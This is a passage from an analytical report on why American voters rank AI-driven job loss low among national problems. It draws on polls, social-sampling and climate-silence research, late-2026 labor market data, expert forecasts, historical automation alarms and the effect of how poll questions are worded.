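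One result does suggest that the firm's questions about worry inflate the answers. In March 2026, 56% of 6,594 respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. Only 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason, even though that includes AI. Mentioning AI apparently led some people to report a worry they would not otherwise have expressed.

The message tests also raise doubts about the claim that parties only follow voters. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. The example it gave predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promised a guaranteed job to anyone replaced. A party that believed these results would have a reason to campaign on AI before voters ranked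 it highly, though survey viewers don't hear the other side's reply, which voters would hear in the November 2026 campaign.

Such a campaign might be about something other than jobs. When Blue Rose Research tested AI messages for candidates for governor, the most effective was a promise that people, not machines, would make important decisions in areas such as health care and legal rights. It raised support by 1.9 percentage points. A promise of protection from AI scams and deepfakes came second, at 1.7 points.

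## How friends, family and coworkers affect the ranking

People also get news and campaign messages from friends, relatives and coworkers, who may repeat or dispute them. A voter who skips every article about AI may still have a sister who lost translation work to it. Personal contacts could therefore raise AI among the public's priorities even if editors and politicians ignored it, or keep it low if nobody brings it up.

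Most of the research on how friends, family and coworkers affect people's priorities is about other issues, especially climate change. Surveys now show roughly how many Americans think they know someone who lost work to AI, but there is very little evidence on how often people talk about it.

### Passing on the news

In their 1955 book *Personal Influence*, Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that the media often influence people in two steps. Some people follow a subject in the media more closely than those around them, then pass on what they learn and their view of what it means. Katz and Lazarsfeld called them opinion leaders, and studied them by interviewing about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. An opinion leader can be an ordinary person, such as a coworker who tries every new AI model and explains it to the rest of the office.

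The second step of the two-step flow can weaken a story as easily as strengthen it. When a company blames AI for layoffs, a friend who works there may say that the firm had simply hired too many people. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether AI will rank high or low, because that depends on what the better-informed people think. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who use AI are more afraid of losing their jobs to it than those who don't, so fear might spread from them to others. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask who talks to whom.

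Friends and family seem to be a fairly common source of information about AI. In a survey of workers and learners by JFF (2026), an American workforce nonprofit, 21% said they looked to friends and family for it, compared with 27% for news articles and 31% for social media. The question covered only information people seek out, and much of what friends say about AI probably comes up unprompted.

### Judging a problem from the people one knows

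People also judge for themselves how common a problem is, apparently by thinking of people they know. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012) tested this in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, using a representative panel in the Netherlands. First, 1,646 people reported their own position on ten characteristics, such as income, health problems and stress at work, and estimated how the Dutch population was spread across seven levels of each. Three months later, 1,416 of them estimated the spread within their own social circle, meaning adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

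Averaged together, the participants' circles looked much like the real Dutch population, but their guesses about the population were further off. Galesic and colleagues could predict those guesses fairly well by taking each person's circle and flattening its peaks and troughs:

estimate = average + s × (share of own circle − average)

The average is the share each income level would have if all seven were equally common, or 14.3%. The constant s, which the researchers set at 0.5, is the weight a person gives to their own circle. If 10% of someone's circle are at the lowest income level, the formula predicts that they will estimate the national share at about 12.1%.

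This suggests that most people may not see job losses from AI. If layoffs fall mainly on translators, illustrators and junior programmers, many people will know nobody affected. A plumber whose friends are mostly other tradespeople, for example, might notice nothing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a similarly uneven decline, with employment falling among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, though its data can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

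But the same formula complicates the argument, because flattening raises low numbers. The Dutch participants overestimated how many people had health problems or conflicts with their partners, since most people had few of either. Someone who knows nobody displaced by AI should likewise overestimate how many such people there are. With just two levels, displaced or not, the average is 50%, so the formula would put that person's guess at 25%. The researchers tested only seven-level scales, so 25% is only a rough illustration. Still, the formula predicts an overestimate, while the theory that people rank job loss low because they don't see it requires an underestimate. Social sampling can explain why an illustrator thinks AI job loss is more common than a plumber does, but it is less useful for explaining why the country as a whole ranks the issue so low.

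### How many people know someone affected

In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 conducted in late July and early August, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that research suggests the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller. That is probably right, but the 27% also includes people who only know someone who lost a job. If everyone knew 100 people and the losses were spread evenly, 27% would know someone affected even if only about 0.3% of people had lost a job to AI.

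When job losses cluster in a few occupations, fewer people know someone who lost a job. Suppose AI displaces 0.5% of workers and each worker knows 100 others. If the losses are spread evenly, about 39% of workers know at least one displaced worker. If the losses all fall within a tenth of the workforce whose members know only one another, nearly everyone in that tenth knows a displaced worker but no one else does, so the overall figure is about 10%.

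A survey by the résumé company Resume Now provides slight evidence of such clustering. According to Allwork.Space's *Long-term Fears Build As 60% of U.S. Workers Say AI Will Cut* (2026), 20% of workers knew someone who had lost a job to AI in the past year, and 13% knew several. If job losses were spread evenly, only about 2% would have known more than one such person. However, a single layoff can affect several colleagues, and some respondents may blame AI for every layoff they hear about.

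These figures are also unstable. A year earlier, Resume Now's *2025 AI Disruption Report* (2025) put the share who knew someone at 43%. The later question covered only the past year, which may explain part of the difference, but few of these respondents probably had good evidence about why their acquaintances lost their jobs. Fortune (2026), reporting on a survey of workers that began in July, points out that even workers can't easily tell whether AI is responsible for changes in their own jobs. Workers in that survey also credited AI with chances for promotion, so some people will hear good news about AI from people they know.

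Online contacts may have less influence than their number suggests. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024) found in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling* that people gave less weight to online contacts than to offline ones when judging how common something was. A viral post by a laid-off designer might therefore do less to convince someone that layoffs are common than a neighbor's layoff would.

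People can worry about AI taking jobs without knowing anyone who has lost one to it. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). In the Axios poll, 27% knew someone who had lost a job to AI. If that share held for adults of all ages, at least about half of those worried would know nobody who had.

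Almost everyone has friends who complain about prices. In the Axios poll, 96% of respondents were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities. Hearing these complaints may be part of why prices rank so far above AI, though by the same logic health costs should rank higher than they do.

### Similar friends, similar fears

Neither the Axios report nor the Allwork.Space report compares the worries of people who know someone affected with those of people who don't. Allwork.Space writes that the growing visibility of job losses "appears to be intensifying concerns", but gives no breakdown to support this.

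Even a strong correlation would not show that people influence one another. Programmers tend to have programmers as friends, and they could share a fear of AI without ever discussing it because the same tools threaten all their jobs. Hartley and colleagues found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed occupations. Someone who already fears AI may also be quicker to blame it when a friend loses a job.

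The Reuters/Ipsos results give some reason to doubt that social circles matter much. Worry varied little by age, gender or education, but AI use at work differs much more by education. Hartley and colleagues found in December 2024 that nearly 50% of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with roughly 20% of those with a high school degree or some college. Graduates presumably also have more friends in exposed jobs. If those friends were a major source of worry, graduates should have been clearly more worried than other people. This evidence is indirect, though, because the question was about the whole household and the news reaches people at every level of education.

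To tell whether friends influence each other's views or just have similar ones, researchers would need to follow the same workers for a year or two and compare people with the same occupation and AI use before and after a friend lost work. Questions about friends can produce useful data. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people about their social circles predicted elections better than asking how they intended to vote. But people may not know why a friend's employer cut a job, even if they know how the friend votes.

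### Staying silent

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described the "spiral of silence" in 1974. In this theory, people fear isolation and keep track of which opinions seem to be gaining ground. Those who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their view look rarer, so more of them fall silent.

Edward Maibach and colleagues suggested in 2016 that something similar happens with climate change. Their version is milder, because it requires only that people seldom hear the subject mentioned and so seldom raise it themselves. In their survey, reported in the Rewilding Institute's *Is There a Climate “Spiral of Silence” in America?* (2016), about two thirds of Americans were at least moderately interested in global warming, but 68% rarely or never discussed it with family and friends, as did 57% of those who were interested. These figures imply that a little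 over half of the people who kept quiet were interested in the subject, so indifference can't fully explain the silence.

More news about global warming did not lead to more conversation about it. The share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month rose from 44% in 2016 to 56% in April 2022, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind, April 2022* (2022), yet 67% still rarely or never discussed it. This suggests that people who read about AI won't automatically talk about it with their friends.

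People who never discuss climate change may just have nothing new to say, rather than being afraid to speak. David Karpf, a communications professor quoted in CleanTechnica's *Why No One Is Talking About Climate Change, In 6 Charts* (2016), thought the main reason for the silence was that climate change is a "quiet crisis", without regular events to bring it into public conversation. The same could easily be true of hiring that slows down a little each year.

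Some experimental evidence does support the spiral, however. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, found that people concerned about climate change became more willing to discuss it after learning that others were more concerned than they had thought. People who express willingness in a study may still not raise the subject with a skeptical relative. But the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication (2023) also cites research that followed people over time and found that talking about climate change can strengthen their views and lead to further conversations.

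### Misjudging what others think

When most members of a group misjudge what the others think, psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance." Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, measured it by asking 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 what percentage of the country was worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared these guesses with polls from the same year that had described the policies identically. Between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low, depending on the question.

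The last column below applies the social sampling formula, with two levels and s at 0.5, to a person whose circle matches the country.

| View | Actual share | Average guess | Guess the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | 58% |
| Supports a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | 59% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% | 65% |
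| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% | 58% |

Flattening alone would leave the average guess above 50%, so it can't explain why people mistook these majorities for minorities. One possible reason is that people can see roughly how well off their friends are but can't see an opinion that nobody mentions. Where people lived made only a small difference. People in the states that voted most heavily for Biden were off by 25.5 points on average, compared with 28.1 in the states that voted most heavily for Trump. People were also no more accurate about their own state than about the nation. Many guesses were close to 25% or 50%, which suggests some participants had little idea and picked a round number.

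George Marshall of Climate Outreach, a British charity, argues that people who don't mention climate change to their friends don't mention it to pollsters either, so politicians avoid it and the news media find little reason to cover it. But fear of disapproval should matter much less in an anonymous online poll. People might also be slower to think of an issue they don't talk about, but seeing AI on a list of issues would correct that, and adding AI to lists barely raised its share.

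Silence about AI could lower its rank by making the threat seem smaller. Sparkman and colleagues point to evidence that people rely heavily on others' reactions to recognize a complex or slow-moving threat. If nobody in the office seems worried about the new software, a worker who is privately worried may decide that it can't be that serious, and coworkers who are also privately worried may make the same mistake.

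The argument about AI here rests almost entirely on the parallel with climate change, which may not hold. Climate change divides Americans by party, which makes it awkward to discuss with family, whereas Harris and Trump voters were similarly pessimistic about AI and jobs in early 2026. People may fear disapproval more at work, where admitting they worry about AI could make them look replaceable, but none of the surveys of AI and jobs described here tested this. The surveys also didn't ask how often people discuss the subject or how many others they think are worried. Americans might underestimate one another's worry about AI, as they do with climate change, or they might overestimate it after years of headlines about a jobs apocalypse. A pollster could find out by adding one question to an existing survey: "What percentage of Americans do you think worry that AI will take jobs?"

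## The view that people are waiting for job losses they can see

People who rank AI low may also be judging the evidence correctly. Employers have not cut jobs on a scale that shows up in national figures, economists expect modest changes this decade, and earlier warnings about automation mostly did not come true. In Wlezien's terms, AI may be a very important issue to people while hardly being a problem yet. Voters can change their priorities quickly, so they may see little reason to put AI first before it does visible damage.

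### The job market in late 2026

Headline US employment figures do not show an AI jobs crisis. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs during the month, close to no change in a workforce this large.

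The unemployment rate makes the job market look better than it is. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 1 million in a year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so the number in work must have fallen slightly too. Unemployment therefore went down because people left the labor force, not because more of them found jobs. Few of them seem to have lost hope of finding work, since in November only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them.

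Over roughly the same year, hourly wages rose by 3% and prices by 3.7%. Most workers could notice the difference in their own budgets, but they could not notice AI's effect on employment.

Comparisons between occupations don't show much of an AI effect either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), divides workers into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were the main reason for the rise, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group. The review also cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 5% of firms said AI had affected their employment at all, and as many reported gains as losses. In November, Federal Reserve economists described the effects so far as "small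 and somewhat mixed" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*), though they did most of their analysis in June.

### Young workers

The best evidence that AI is already causing job losses concerns workers in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with June 2026. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

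*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the full paper, draws this evidence from payroll records for millions of workers. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and it kept growing well after interest rates peaked. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. However, the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the results as a description of what happened, not as proof that AI caused it.

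Remote work is one rival explanation for the fall in entry-level employment, because it makes junior staff harder to train. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler on job postings and new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. But the jobs people can do from home tend to be the ones AI can help with (a correlation of 0.7), so the two effects are hard to separate.

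Higher interest rates may also explain some of the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work by Iscenko and Millet showing that job postings in exposed occupations started to fall that year, before ChatGPT was released. AI can't have caused that early fall, but it could have caused some of the later decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, when AI was far more capable and more firms were using it. The most plausible explanation seems to be a mix of causes, with interest rates and remote work mattering more at first and AI mattering more since.

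Two papers from September 2026 appear to contradict each other. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August, when they look for their first jobs, did not spike in 2026 compared with the previous four summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%.

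Both could be right. Job losses among computer science graduates might not show up in an average that includes nurses and teachers. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, despite earning less. If the damage began in 2024, comparing 2026 with the previous four summers would understate it.

Findings from outside the United States are also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a Swedish study that found declines among young workers in exposed occupations, similar to those in the United States. A large Danish study described by SIEPR matched workers' use of AI to employment records and found no effect yet on jobs, hours or earnings. In the euro area, unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds was 15.1% in early 2026, only 0.6 points above its 2023 average, and the European Central Bank said it could not yet attribute the pattern to AI or remote work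 (*The Capability Transfer*, 2026).

Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the gap would affect a small part of the electorate. Most voters are not in their early twenties, and many who are don't work in occupations exposed to AI.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Announced layoffs are easier for the public to see than vacancies that never open. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). Companies blamed AI for 20,992 of the cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*).

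Consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, now cite AI in explaining layoffs, according to a Challenger executive quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. They attributed 142,393 of these to AI, or about 13,000 a month. Employers nationwide lay off or fire at least 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the cuts attributed to AI equal less than 1% of that total.

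The count of job cuts attributed to AI could be too low or too high. It covers announced plans, so it misses small firms and quiet dismissals. SIEPR also gives reasons to doubt the companies' explanations, since some seem to be cutting jobs to free up cash for AI investment or to reverse excessive hiring during the pandemic. Chief executives may well prefer to tell investors that they are automating work than that they hired too many people.

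SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, in a YouGov survey that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer. Among the roughly 165 million Americans in work, 3% would be about 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 AI-related cuts that Challenger has counted since 2023. The survey estimate is uncertain because fewer than 40 respondents reported losing a job to AI. By either measure, at least 95% of workers have not lost a job to AI as far as they know.

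### What the public and the experts forecast

Voters could still have reason to put AI first if experts expected severe job losses soon. Some prominent people do, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. But most of the experts in the most detailed comparison so far expect much smaller losses.

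*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The main measure for jobs was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast, with company employees and policy researchers combined as AI experts.

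| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |

The public expected slightly smaller declines than the economists did. Such mild expectations help explain how most Americans can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without treating it as the country's main problem, since polls usually ask about the direction of the change and not its size. With about 270 million adults, a fall of 0.6 points by 2030 would be about 1.6 million people, some of them accounted for by an aging population. Forecasts of economic growth in the second half of the 2020s were just as mild, with a median of 2.4% a year for the public and 2.5% for each of the other groups, close to the recent rate.

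On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. But they expected a long delay between a technology's arrival and its effects on the economy, as happened with electricity and personal computers.

These forecasts may be unrepresentative and out of date. The survey took eight hours on average and paid members of the public $30 or $40, so the people who finished it were probably unusual. AI has also advanced a great deal since they answered. By November 2026, participation had fallen to 61.8%, below the public's forecast for 2030, though AI wasn't necessarily the cause.

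The medians also leave out the worst outcomes. In the study's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average and the public 18%. If it happened, the economists expected participation to be 55.0% in 2050, compared with 59.2% if AI progressed slowly. That 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people out of 270 million adults, which the researchers round down to 10 million. The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario were also very uncertain, and combining their individual forecasts gives roughly a one in seven chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050.

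Experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. That makes waiting for evidence from the job market more reasonable, because even economists don't know how many jobs will be lost, and voters can't find out by watching AI pass more tests.

### Earlier alarms about automation

Americans have heard similar warnings before. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", and during the Depression many people blamed machines for the lack of work. Unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, and Gallup's polls from 1935 to 1937 found it to be the leading national problem. The polls don't show whether people blamed machines or the slump, but they were plainly responding to losses they could see. Unemployment almost vanished during the Second World War.

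The early 1960s are a closer parallel. Unemployment was near 7% in 1961, and President Kennedy said in 1962 that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade. The public mostly named other problems to Gallup, first keeping the peace with the Soviet Union and then civil rights and Vietnam. In 1964 Congress set up a national commission on automation. By the time it reported in 1966, unemployment was below 4%.

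In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2017, 72% of Americans told Pew that they worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs. But when Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, the most common answer was the government. Unemployment fell to a fifty-year low in 2019.

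In the 1960s and the 2010s, people worried about automation, or heard their leaders worry, but ranked other problems higher. They were mostly right, at least for the country as a whole, though some typesetters and assembly workers lost their trades. This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Historians call these episodes "alarms" because mass unemployment didn't follow, and a list of false alarms can't show how often such warnings are false. Earlier machines also replaced a narrower range of skills. If AI can do most office work, displaced office workers may find it harder to move into other office jobs.

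### How quickly priorities can change

Voters who are waiting for visible job losses could become concerned quickly once the losses arrive. Economic problems rose from 16% of answers to Gallup's open question in December 2006 to 86% in February 2009. Over the same 26 months, unemployment rose from 4.4% to 8.3% as house prices collapsed and large banks failed.

Many of the people whose answers changed had presumably cared about jobs all along, but in 2006 they had no reason to call them a problem. No campaign to make people care about the economy could have produced a change of 70 points. The same could happen with AI, so a share of 1% now is almost no guide to what the share would be after a year of mass layoffs.

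The comparison is limited because Gallup's figure covers every economic answer, including those about banks and fuel prices, so fear of unemployment was only part of the rise. Many people who never feared for their jobs were losing savings and the value of their homes. AI might instead raise share prices while it eliminates work, so retired homeowners could do well while young people can't find a first job.

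### Would people see AI job losses coming?

Waiting for visible job losses makes sense only if they will be easy to see, and the losses so far have been hard to see. Most of the shortfall in jobs among young workers comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have existed if growth had continued, so nobody was laid off from them. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be responsible, according to the researchers who made the estimate.

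Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 10% of its staff leave each year, and it replaces only half of them. After five years it has about 774 employees, nearly a quarter fewer, without laying anyone off. If a recession cut that many jobs at one company, it would make the local news. Here the people who lose out are applicants who never worked there, and they can't know that the job would once have existed.

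Unemployment statistics also miss graduates who take worse jobs or go back to studying. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects AI to disrupt one occupation after another over years or decades, some of them quickly, while recessions still determine the overall unemployment rate. If he is right, AI may never produce a month like February 2009. Translators could have a terrible year, then accountants, then paralegals, with most of the workforce unaffected each time.

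A recession could make the job losses visible all at once, if it prompted companies to use AI in place of staff they would otherwise have kept. But voters would then have good reason to name "the economy" as their main concern, and they could blame the recession for losses that AI had made permanent.

### The cost of waiting

Even a clear signal could come too late. Congress passed a large stimulus in February 2009, 14 months into the recession. That was very fast by its standards, but unemployment still rose to 10% that October. The stimulus used familiar tools, mainly tax cuts, benefits and public spending. A response to permanent losses might need new training programs, a different tax system or a new kind of income support, all of which would take longer to design and set up.

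How much this matters depends on how much help loses its value when it comes late. Suppose that preparing costs 10 units, now or later, and that preparing now would prevent 100 units of harm if the losses come. Let p be the chance that they do. If preparing after the losses begin would still prevent 60 units, then:

value of preparing now = 100p − 10

value of waiting = p × (60 − 10) = 50p

Preparing now is better only if the probability p is above 20%. If late preparation would prevent only 20 units, waiting is worth 10p and the threshold falls to about 11%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why two people who agree on the odds can disagree about waiting. Someone who thinks Congress could improvise a good response in six months can reasonably wait at odds that would worry someone who thinks it would need five years.

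Some evidence suggests that programs already in place can help. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The program shortened their time out of work by more than three months on average and raised their total earnings by over $18,000. Congress created it in 1962, long before Chinese imports surged in the 2000s. A similar program for workers displaced by AI would have to decide who qualifies, which would be difficult when neither the worker nor the employer can say for certain what part AI played in the job loss.

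Governments that prepare early may also prepare for the wrong thing. In the forecasting study, 72% of economists supported retraining focused on AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public supported both retraining and the broader measures. If a government built a job guarantee in 2027 and the losses never came, it would have spent money that people wanted for health care. Waiting therefore has advantages when experts disagree this much about the remedy.

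The objection about delay applies more to governments than to voters. Voters can put the cost of living first and still want officials to prepare for AI. Legislatures deal with many subjects that almost nobody calls the country's biggest problem, including bank supervision and pandemic stockpiles. But this work is easy to postpone, and politicians who see no votes in it may leave it until unemployment has started to rise.

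## The view that the low rank comes from how questions are asked and counted

Some people may rank AI low because they are waiting for visible job losses, but the polls could also understate how much the public cares about AI and jobs. Gallup asks only about the problem facing the country "today", and it sorts the answers into categories, several of which could include a fear of losing work to AI.

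### Asking about the future instead of today

The best evidence that wording matters comes from surveys about climate change. In 2009, hardly any Americans named the environment as the country's most important problem. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports three experiments from that year that tested whether asking differently would change the answer.

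In the first, 906 adults on a national internet panel each answered one of four open questions, assigned at random. The table counts each person's first answer.

| What people had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Debt or government spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 6% |
| The most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 2% |
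| The most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 1% |
| The world's most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% | 2% |

With the last wording, which included the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it," global warming and the environment became the most common answer. Yeager and colleagues added the phrase because people might take a threat seriously but not name it if they expect society to deal with it in time.

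The second experiment, a telephone survey of 1,005 adults, compared only the first and last wordings. Mentions of the environment rose from 2% to 21%, and mentions of the economy fell from 54% to 16%. In the same survey, 76% wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into serious future problems. Respondents did not have to say what the government should do less of, so that figure is less impressive than it seems.

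The third experiment tested 12 wordings on 3,486 online volunteers. Asking about the world instead of the country raised mentions of the environment by about 10 percentage points. Asking about the future instead of today added 6 points, and the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" added 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no difference.

The biggest gain came from asking about the world. Asking about the country's future instead of its present raised the share of people naming the environment from 1% to only 3% or 4%. Adding "if nothing is done to stop it" raised it to between 5% and 8%.

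Yeager and colleagues also estimated how much each change multiplied the odds of naming the environment, meaning the share who named it divided by the share who didn't. The multipliers were 3.20 for the future, 1.42 for "if nothing is done to stop it" and 4.38 for the world. If AI started at 1% (odds of 0.0101) and responded in the same way, the results would be:

future problem for the country: 0.0101 × 3.20 × 1.42 = 0.046, or about 4% of people

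future problem for the world: 0.046 × 4.38 = 0.20, or about 17% of people

The effect of wording depends on the issue, so the results for AI could be quite different. Debt did worse under the new wordings, presumably because few people think of America's debt as a problem for the world. It did better when Gallup asked what the nation's biggest problem would be in 25 years. Yeager and colleagues cite a 2010 Gallup report whose headline named jobs as the top problem at the time and the deficit as the top one in the future. Asking about the world and asking about the future could both raise the ranking of AI job loss, since workers in many countries face it and people expect much of the harm to come later.

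In the Public First poll, AI ranked high among people's concerns for the next five years. Asking about the future may have raised its rank, but the poll had no comparison group that was asked about today.

Even a large effect would not prove the usual ranking wrong. Yeager and colleagues did not consider the traditional question flawed and recommended asking both it and the version about the future. The future wording reveals concern that Gallup's question misses, but it doesn't show what people would give up to act on it now.

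### How pollsters sort open answers

Open questions can also hide worry about AI when the answers are grouped. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in July and sorted their answers into nearly 50 categories. Fewer than half a percent, at most about six people, gave an answer that Gallup counted under computers and technology. About ten named unemployment or jobs, and only about one of those ten was under 35. So few people answered this way that the age pattern could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that young people's fears about AI were showing up as answers about jobs.

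The next table uses invented answers to show how people with similar fears could be counted in different categories. The shares are from Gallup's September 2026 results.

| Invented answer | Likely Gallup category | Share naming it |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence is out of control" | Advancement of computers/technology | 1% |
| "My daughter can't find work" | Unemployment/jobs | 1% |
| "Tech billionaires will end up with everything" | Gap between rich and poor | 2% |
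| "Nobody will pay for what I do anymore" | Wage issues | 1% |
| "The economy" | Economy in general | 11% |
| "Congress is asleep while machines take over" | Government/poor leadership | 30% |

A different coder might put the last answer under technology. Recording it under both categories would solve that problem, and Gallup can count more than one answer per person. But if someone says only "the economy", no coder can tell that they were thinking about AI, even if a chatbot had just taken over half their work.

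Broader categories make specific concerns harder to see. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a June survey of 2,000 registered voters in which an AI tool sorted the open answers. The published categories were as broad as "Economy" (34%) and "Politics" (12%). Gallup's 107-country survey had a separate category for work, but its economic category also covered living standards, rising prices and low wages, according to Semafor. A translator in Brazil who blamed AI for lower fees could therefore have counted as worried about the economy.

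### Five answers instead of one

People who rank prices first may still rank jobs or AI second or third. The December 2025 poll by AP-NORC (2025) can pick up some of those lower priorities, because it asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Software sorted the answers, a human coder checked the sorting, and the pollsters then merged the answers into broader categories. The table compares the results with Gallup's for the same month.

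| Category | Gallup, December 2025 | AP-NORC, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any economic problem | 35% | 71% |
| Economy in general | 17% | 22% |
| Unemployment and jobs | 3% | 14% |
| Wages | 2% | 8% |
| Inequality | 2% | 5% |
| Technology | 1% or less | 3% (with social media and AI) |

The share naming jobs was almost five times as high in the AP-NORC poll as in Gallup's. Part of the difference is because AP-NORC left out people who gave no valid answer and asked about the government's work rather than the country's main problem. Still, the comparison is good evidence that Gallup's question understates how many Americans think of jobs as a public problem.

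The AP-NORC poll is much weaker evidence of hidden worry about AI. Only 27 people mentioned technology, social media or AI, even though respondents could name five problems. The environment or climate change was named by 12%, compared with less than half a percent in Gallup's poll the following month. AP-NORC asked about problems facing "the United States and the world", and Yeager and colleagues' results suggest that this wording would lead more people to name the environment. So people can name a slow-moving issue far more often in this kind of poll, but AI gained little.

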